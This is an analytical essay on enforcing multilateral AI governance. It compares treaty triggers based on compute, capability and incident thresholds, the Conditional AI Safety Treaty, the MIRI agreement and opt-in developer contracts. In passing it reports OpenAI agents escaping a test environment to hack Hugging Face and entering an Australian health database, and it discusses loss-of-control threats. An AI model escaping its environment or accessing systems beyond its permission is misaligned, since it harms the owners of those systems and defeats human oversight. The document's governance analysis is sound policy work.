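# Trigger and opt-in designs for enforcing multilateral AI governance

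## Background: consent, jurisdiction and the proposals of 2026

Multilateral AI governance is the effort by groups of states to set common rules for the most capable AI systems, check whether the developers of those systems comply, and act when they don't. These frontier developers are companies or state-run projects that train the most advanced models. A multilateral AI body is an organisation that several states set up to do some or all of this work. It needs authority over frontier developers, which it could get in two ways. States could agree on a danger line and act together against anyone who crosses it, or developers could agree to the body's rules themselves and be bound by that agreement.

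Suppose a company has its staff and data centres in a state that has joined no AI agreement. It is training a model that other governments believe could help an amateur build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The company disagrees, and its government sides with it. Who may stop the training, and on what authority?

The company's own government may send inspectors into the data centre or order the company to switch things off, since a state has authority over what happens on its territory. The other governments can keep the finished model out of their own markets and forbid their own firms to sell the company chips. But they need the host state's permission to inspect the data centre or order anything switched off, even if they sign a treaty with one another.

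### The consent rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party (a state that has not joined it) unless that state consents. For obligations, Article 35 requires the state to accept in writing. So if fifty states agreed that nobody anywhere may train a model with more than a certain amount of compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI), a fifty-first state that had not consented would owe them nothing under that agreement.

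A treaty rule can slowly become customary law, which binds states generally, including those that never joined the treaty. This happens once enough states follow the rule because they regard it as law. Frontier AI has no such body of practice yet, and a state that objects from the outset can usually exempt itself. Efforts to set rules on cyberattacks have moved slowly. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column by a defence and technology adviser, traces them to a UN expert group that first met in 2004. The group took until 2015 to produce 11 norms of responsible behaviour, all of them voluntary, and the permanent UN mechanism that now continues the work is still non-binding.

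Frontier developers are mostly companies, so a treaty ordinarily reaches them in two steps. The treaty puts duties on governments, and each government then uses its own law to put duties on the firms within its jurisdiction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material into weapons, works this way. A state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, then passes on the requirements through national law, which obliges reactor operators to keep accounts of their material and let inspectors in. If an operator refuses to admit inspectors, the agency takes the matter up with the state. It cannot fine the operator or arrest anyone.

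Power over a company therefore lies primarily with the government that hosts it, and the United States demonstrated this power in June 2026. The Trump administration issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using the newest models from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but took both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the directive "strictly nationalist" and made what he described as a forceful plea for access. He could do little more than plead, because France had no power to order the models restored or withdrawn.

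### The Security Council exception

The fifteen-member UN Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace and security, can bind a state that has agreed to no rules on AI. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or communications. If it considers those measures inadequate, it may turn to armed force under Article 42. Every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions because it agreed to do so in Article 25, and Article 103 ranks duties under the Charter above duties under any other treaty.

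The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion. In the case of the unwilling company, it could decide that the training run is such a threat, order the host government to halt it, and order every other government to stop chip shipments. Those orders would bind the host although it had never signed anything about AI, because in a sense it consented when it joined the UN. But nothing obliges the Council to act, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision.

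Even here, the orders go to governments. When the Council puts a company on a sanctions list, banks and customs officers acting under national law freeze the money and stop the goods.

### Two designs and three kinds of outsider

A collective-security trigger is an agreed condition that allows or obliges states to act together against the source of a danger once they find that the condition has been met. They do not need the source's consent. The condition usually includes a measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, a capability that a model shows in testing, or an incident of a given severity.

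Opt-in jurisdiction is authority that a body has over a developer because the developer accepted it, for instance by signing a contract with terms on inspection and penalties. The body does not need a finding of danger to check a developer, so it can do so long before anything has gone wrong. However, it can check only developers that have accepted its authority.

A treaty with a trigger commits its parties to act together, but under Article 34 it gives them no new rights against a non-party. If a company in a non-party state crosses the treaty's threshold, the parties can jointly use the powers they already had over their own markets and exports. They can also hand the case to a body with power to act on it, which is called referral. For compulsion, that body is the Security Council. Without the Council, one state may use force against another only on narrow grounds, such as self-defence.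 A trigger meant to apply "member or not" therefore depends on either the Council or the parties' economic weight.

Both designs have to deal with actors that have not accepted the rules, and the difficulty varies with the actor. A non-party state that runs its own AI project, perhaps inside its defence ministry, is the hardest to reach, because the government that would have to stop the project is the one running it. A private developer based in a non-party state has a government that could restrain it but has chosen not to, so other states can try to persuade both the government and the company. No rule of international law protects a developer that is based in a party state but has declined to opt in. That state's parliament could make membership compulsory, though the scheme would then no longer be opt-in, and whether it does so is a matter of domestic politics.

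### The leaders' call of 21 September

Governments have come closest to endorsing a trigger in one clause of a September 2026 statement. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the first 22 signatures, from the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day.

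The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

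That last clause partly resembles a collective-security trigger, but when a model passes the threshold, the only consequence is a meeting. The statement does not require the states to act after they meet or penalise the developer, and it leaves open whether models from developers in non-party states would count. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, it is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate all of this. The comparison with the IAEA makes the proposal sound a little stronger than it is, since the IAEA has inspectors in the field and treaties that oblige states to admit them.

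Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and a column in The Indian Express reported that India did not either. The column describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. If the signatories alone set up their institution, nearly all the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest models would be based in non-party states. The signatories would have some leverage over these companies as customers, but almost none as host countries.

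Some developing countries have had a further reason for caution. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiation of the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that developing countries objected during the talks to AI safety as a topic because they suspected it might be used to deny them the technology. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. The September text, which Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed, addresses this concern with a promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

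### The Security Council session of 23 September

Two days after the leaders' call, the UN Security Council, the one body with power over non-parties, took up the subject. France, which held the presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had met on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. This was its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an overview from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Members had recent cases to consider. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the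 day of the session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and therefore falls within the Council's remit. The argument has legal weight because a threat to the peace is grounds for action under Chapter VII. But a briefing falls well short of a finding under Article 39, which would require nine votes and no veto.

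The heads of two leading American AI developers made proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both sets of proposals, and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds that Amodei wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents.

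Apart from the weapons ban, all of this concerns detecting dangers and telling others about them. OpenAI had gone further in June, when Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should let countries act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). That proposal is much closer to a trigger than anything in the reported requests to the Council.

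The United States rejected the move toward international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that Washington "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (News, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). ("Superintelligence" is President Trump's preferred word for AI in general.) Kratsios said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future and that international bodies should stick to sharing good practice (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He left regulation to national legislatures, saying that Congress would regulate AI for Americans and that other legislatures should do the same for their own people. This position treats the host state's authority over developers as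 a matter of principle, and the United States has a veto on the Council.

Russia, which also has a veto, took a similar position on who should set the controls. According to the summary in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, its deputy ambassador said that human control over AI comes first but that each state should decide on the controls at national level.

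China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that technology giants should submit to regulation by law. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony". China has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation and favours governance centred on the UN. It has not said in any of this that an international body may give orders to a Chinese developer, and its absence from the September call suggests some reluctance to agree to that.

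### The US-China channel, the Paris call and the Manchester Compact

Washington objects to global rules but has agreed to a bilateral arrangement with Beijing. Before Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to The Indian Express, they agreed after the summit on a mechanism to communicate about incidents and planned a dedicated dialogue for November. Such a channel lets either government warn the other or ask what is happening, but gives neither the right to inspect the other's developers. It is still useful for a trigger, because states can't respond jointly to an event they haven't heard about, and most of the places where such an event would begin are in these two countries.

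The next proposal was the Paris call for AI safety, which came out of a video meeting that Macron held with about fifty participants on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with companies and civil society groups. Britain and Japan took part in the talks but are not among the signatories listed in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the talks. His presence seems at odds with Kratsios's speech seven weeks earlier, though the US government may only have wanted to know what was being planned. The signatories want a shared framework for assessing risks, publication of non-sensitive results, and better early warning. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the seven participating companies, so the call has a small opt-in element. But the French presidency's communiqué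 gave no timetable or sanctions regime, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed, and a developer that broke its commitments would face little more than embarrassment.

Britain wants to work through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had spoken in the UN Security Council of "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and proposed that it cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). The United States and China are both G20 members, but the G20 has no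 power to bind either, so the Compact would rest entirely on consent. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). International rules normally reach companies through national law, so a state that agrees to principles first may have no statute with which to apply them.

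### Who can enforce rules on developers in December 2026

No global body can, in practice, enforce rules on frontier AI developers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses evidence and has no power over developers. The General Assembly could back a new institution by a large majority, but under the Charter its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations to states. The Security Council has the legal power but has not used it on a frontier developer, and one of the permanent members that could veto such action has publicly told the Council not to get involved.

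National governments can act, and so can the European Union, whose AI legislation is binding. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made this the core of his criticism of the September call. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his argument that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the US government could hold the leading developers to account at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against computer intrusion. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, also looks to national governments first. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), urged every country to license developers and to bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

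Spielkamp's argument is strong for companies that are based in the United States or depend on European customers, which include most of today's frontier AI developers. It is weaker for the company in the hypothetical case, whose host government supports it. If that company can do without foreign customers, nobody can use European law to halt its training run. For now, the White House relies on a voluntary accord with US developers, which Trump called "morally binding".

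## The case for a collective-security trigger

Advocates of a trigger are concerned about companies that European law can't reach and that their own governments won't restrain. If states agreed in advance on the danger line and the response to crossing it, then in an emergency they would only have to decide whether someone had crossed it, rather than start negotiating about AI.

### From threshold to response

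The states start by writing down a condition that an engineer could check. A fixed amount of computing power is easier to check than "dangerously capable AI", because even governments that distrust each other can calculate how much a model used. The developer and its critics would disagree every time about whether a model was dangerously capable. The agreement also has to name someone who can change the threshold, because developers learn to build the same model with less computing power each year.

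The states then need evidence that a developer has met the condition. On their own territory, they can send inspectors and require developers to report training runs and cloud companies to report which customers rent large numbers of chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists other methods that need no help from the developer, including satellite and infrared images of data centres, records of electricity use, customs data and financial intelligence. To monitor developers in a non-party state, the parties have little beyond these methods, spies and whistleblowers.

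An infrared image may show that a data centre is running hot, but it can't show what the chips are computing, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a finding. The agreement must specify who votes, how sure they must be, and how long the accused has to reply. These rules matter because a veto can block a correct finding and a hurried vote can produce a false one.

After a finding, the states choose from a list of measures they drew up beforehand. They usually start with the mildest, so a developer that stops early avoids the harsher ones. The list might include, from mildest to harshest, a demand for information, an inspection, an order to pause, a cut-off of chips, financial sanctions, and sabotage or military force.

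The states should lift the penalties once the developer halts and inspectors confirm it, since otherwise the developer gains nothing by halting. A clear end point also helps persuade other governments that the aim was to stop one training run, not to cripple a rival's industry.

### Compute, capability and incidents

Most proposals use training compute as the threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and large stocks of specialised chips are hard to hide. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, although this empirical pattern could break down.

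Laws and proposals set very different compute thresholds. The lowest in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10²¹ FLOP, from a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The highest is 10²⁶, 100,000 times higher, from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Part of the gap comes from what crossing the threshold triggers. Biden's order only required developers to report their runs, and people who write treaties to prevent a catastrophe generally want a lower threshold.

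A capability threshold is closer to the danger. Testers might check whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it can copy itself to other computers. But the tests are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology doesn't show that it can help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and work backwards to a practical test. Timing is also a problem, because testers can't establish that a model has crossed the threshold until the developer has built at least part of it.

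With an incident threshold, the states respond after something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control and disabling a hospital network. They have far less to argue about, but somebody has already been harmed. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and politicians may react only to concrete harm of this sort, and they treat incident reporting as groundwork for any treaty.

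*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined an expert survey with a public consultation, treats red lines as a further type. A red line is usually a behaviour or use of AI that states would forbid outright. It can set off a trigger only if someone can tell when a developer has crossed it, so in practice the trigger tends to be a capability test or an incident.

Governments have found it easier to agree that thresholds should exist than to agree on what should happen when a developer crosses one. The countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" among the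 questions that came out of discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, they have not done so.

The mildest consequence is a meeting, which is all that the leaders' call of September 2026 provides for. A stronger agreement could let a body order the developer to pause, with the developer's own government enforcing the order. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on such orders. An agreement could also let states act against the source of the danger themselves, regardless of what its government had agreed to. The agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 allows this.

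### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and Barten, who work at the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, drew up the treaty with Martin after reviewing the proposals that had appeared since 2023. Under the treaty, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of training compute comes under oversight. Exceeding that amount is not an offence, and the developer has to pause only if the overseers find an unacceptable risk.

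Under the treaty, a network of AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and decide how to count compute, and could add other measures to the threshold. These institutes are public bodies that test models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries. China had no official institute in early 2025, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level. As an example of such a level, Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's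 security and management.

The paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but under the detailed terms they only judge the risk, and the party states must make sure that the developer stops. An institute can't switch off a data centre, and the terms include no penalty for a government that ignores a finding against its own leading company. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. Foreign governments would largely depend on American testers to warn them about a dangerous American model.

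The treaty binds the states that join and, through their laws, every developer on their territory, whether or not the developer agrees. Ideally, it also covers military projects. Companies in non-party states are mostly out of reach. If one of them rented chips from a cloud provider in a party state, the rental would appear in the provider's reports, and officials who track chip sales might notice a large purchase. But if the company owned its chips and had its government's support, like the one in the hypothetical case, the treaty would give nobody any new power to stop it.

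Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty would work only if the United States and China joined. The prospects of both joining are poor. The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### The MIRI agreement

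Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian research group whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

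They would rather have limited capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone has trained it. So they limit compute:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
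| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because training methods improve. By their figures, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after one more year of progress a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3's capability. For the same reason, the agreement restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which they admit is controversial.

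Article V slows evasion by requiring parties to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The monitoring has to start with the chips because a data centre with 100,000 H100s working together without loss would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, before anyone could organise a response.

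An Executive Council runs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can add others. Both countries must agree to any positive decision, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that handles daily work. The head of that body can change a compute threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

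An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council had fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and took most decisions by majority, so no single state could have blocked an inspection. Scher and colleagues dropped this design, arguing that the rules should reflect who holds power over AI. The change probably makes the United States and China more likely to sign, but the Council less likely to rule against either of them.

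Most of the evidence would come from the parties' own intelligence services, declarations, and whistleblowers, whom the parties must protect and offer asylum. If one party suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and force. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended, because Article II treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

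Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to discourage and prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. A small country could therefore stay out of a confrontation if it did not obstruct the states taking part. Scher and colleagues compare this duty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise not to help other states get the bomb. They consider such a promise too weak for AI, because the world has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea building nuclear weapons, but they think a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. Article I also bars non-parties from unsupervised ownership of AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and Article VI generally requires parties to refuse to sell them any.

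Article XII lets a party act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the party should begin with measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chip clusters, or use military action to disable or destroy the hardware. It must keep the action necessary and proportionate, and may not use it to take territory or change a government. It must also publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state itself decides the threat has gone.

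A party can take any of these actions without permission. The Council must review each action, but no provision requires the acting state to wait for the result. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. Their shared commitment is therefore mostly to tolerate the response, which one powerful state could carry out alone.

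The agreement binds only its parties. Article XII invokes self-defence, but lawyers would dispute whether that covers a strike on a data centre in a non-party state. In practice, though, the agreement is a plan for acting against anyone, including the company in the hypothetical case, a secret project inside a defence ministry, and a state that has left. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. The other parties may still act against it after it leaves.

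### The argument for acting without consent

The case for a trigger rests on the claim that the harm would reach states that had not accepted the risk. A country with lax building standards mostly endangers people inside it, so other governments can leave it alone. A pandemic virus designed with a model's help could kill people in countries that had no say in the model's development. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that works on technology and security, limits its proposed binding rules to dangers of this kind. The rules would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for systems above a threshold of compute and capability. Governments would keep full discretion over matters such as data policy and content regulation.

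How much coercion a collective-security trigger can justify depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A government that believes such figures has a serious argument for stopping a non-party's training run by almost any means. A government that expects AI to cause grave but recoverable damage could still defend chip controls or sanctions, but would find air strikes much harder to defend.

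Voluntary schemes also have a selection problem. Developers that cut corners have the most to lose from inspection, so they are the least likely to volunteer, although inspectors most need to see their work. Developers that already test their models carefully lose little by accepting inspection, but they cannot fix the problem by slowing down, because the others would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. These are rough guesses, but the argument holds as long as someone catches up eventually. Scher and colleagues have similar doubts about voluntary chip registration, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

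A conditional treaty is also attractive because states give up little at the outset. Governments that would never sign a ban might promise to pause a model if testers find a serious danger. Those that doubt testers will find one can expect to lose little by signing, and those that fear such a finding get the protection they want. The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues has this advantage, since developers above the threshold would face audits but could keep working, whereas the MIRI agreement would require the largest training runs to stop on the first day.

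States have little reason to help police a technology they can't use, so even a narrow set of binding rules may have to offer them access in return. ICT4Peace expects that few states will support a binding regime on extreme risks unless it also gives them access to AI, for instance through shared regional computing and help with adapting open models.

If everyone knows the response in advance, states may never have to carry it out. Scher and colleagues spelled out Article XII for this reason, although they note that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. A government that expects others to disable its data centre before training finishes has little to gain by starting, even if it can live with sanctions. Moving the chips to known sites makes the threat more credible because other states can find them.

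Deterrence can fail, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The sanctions made the programme expensive but did not remove it, so a threat to destroy a country's AI chips might work better. It might work worse if that country had nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone would dare to attack it.

### Setting the line early

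Critics object that a trigger lets developers race up to the threshold and then relies on everyone to stop. If the condition is a tested capability, the dangerous model may already exist when the states act, and someone may have copied or stolen it. A ban on further training would do nothing about those copies. Scher and colleagues give much the same reason for not waiting. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, and that requires far more intrusive monitoring.

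States can set the threshold well below the point of danger, and a compute threshold can apply to a planned run, before there is any model to steal. Scher and colleagues tried to do this with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves some room for error about where the danger begins. They point out that arms-control treaties have set limits below what states already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. The earlier draft for the book warns against delay more bluntly. It advises against even building the means to shut down AI research and then holding them in reserve, on the grounds that the situation probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

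However, an early line covers many harmless models. It also removes much of the appeal of a conditional treaty, because governments have to restrain their developers before they can point to any danger. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their limits does not exist. They outline a slower route in which the United States and China would first make declarations and share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept verified limits.

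Other proposals use several thresholds, so that the burden grows with the risk. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a joint international laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty gets some of the same benefit from testing during development, since the institutes might notice a dangerous capability as it emerged and have the training run stopped. States would have to keep revising all of these thresholds as training methods improved. Miotti and Wasil proposed meeting in Geneva at least once a year to do so, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions might be needed every couple of months.

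## The case for letting developers opt in

The treaties that Scholefield's group and MIRI drafted depend on the United States and China agreeing to them, but a company can sign a contract with an international body before either country agrees. The company would agree to follow the body's rules, let it check compliance, and accept its rulings, much as two businesses agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision.

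A few states could start the body with a short agreement, or give its work to an existing organisation. They would have to supply money, technical staff and a first set of rules, but none would need to host a frontier developer.

### What a developer would accept

The United States already makes binding security agreements with individual companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, can impose conditions on a deal. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The same requirements would suit a contract with an AI developer.

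The contract would first have to define who counts as the developer, because if only the parent company signed, it could train its riskiest model in a subsidiary that the contract didn't bind. The company would agree to submit each model above a threshold for testing before release. Testing at that point may come too late, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a testing environment. A better starting point for the testing requirement is the day the company first runs the model on its own systems.

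Evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say evaluators often get too little of each, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A contract could list which systems and documents evaluators may see and how many weeks they get. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

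Incident reports need a deadline. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned in August that its agent had got into the Australian health portal, but the company told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The delay would have breached a contract with a 72-hour deadline, even if the intrusion had done no harm.

After a bad test result or an incident, the body could order the company to repair a safeguard, postpone a release or pause a training run. The company could appeal, but it would have to comply in the meantime, because otherwise it could finish training before anyone heard the appeal. Penalties might start with a published finding, then rise to fines and finally to withdrawal of the body's certificate.

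### What it would get, and how it could leave

Most of the benefits would have to come from states. Member states could accept the body's certificate in place of their own tests, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat similar tests in every market and fewer governments would see its secrets. They could also buy AI only from certified developers. A government can often do that through its purchasing rules, without passing a law for the whole industry.

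A company that follows the rules might also want protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a national version of this bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. An international body couldn't grant this protection, because only national lawmakers can change a country's law on damages. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the governments that signed the Paris call have promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. Full immunity would be bad for the public, since a company that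 can't be sued has less reason to take care. A narrower protection could lapse if the company had hidden a test result or an incident.

The body could share security information with its members from the start, without any change in national law. If one member's agents escaped through a flaw in common software, the body could warn the other members the same day. Altman asked the Security Council for secure channels of roughly this kind.

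Opting in would commit a developer to very little if it could leave overnight. The MIRI agreement requires states to give twelve months' notice, and a similar period could apply to companies. A company would keep all its duties during that time, and it couldn't end an open investigation by leaving. It should also keep reporting incidents involving models the body had certified, because customers would still be using them. In return, the company could be allowed to leave sooner if the body greatly expanded the rules.

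### Arbitration and the New York Convention

If a developer signs and then refuses to let evaluators see a model in training, the body could sue for breach of contract in the country where it has its own headquarters. But that court's judgment might be hard to enforce in California or Beijing, because few countries have joined a general treaty on enforcing each other's judgments.

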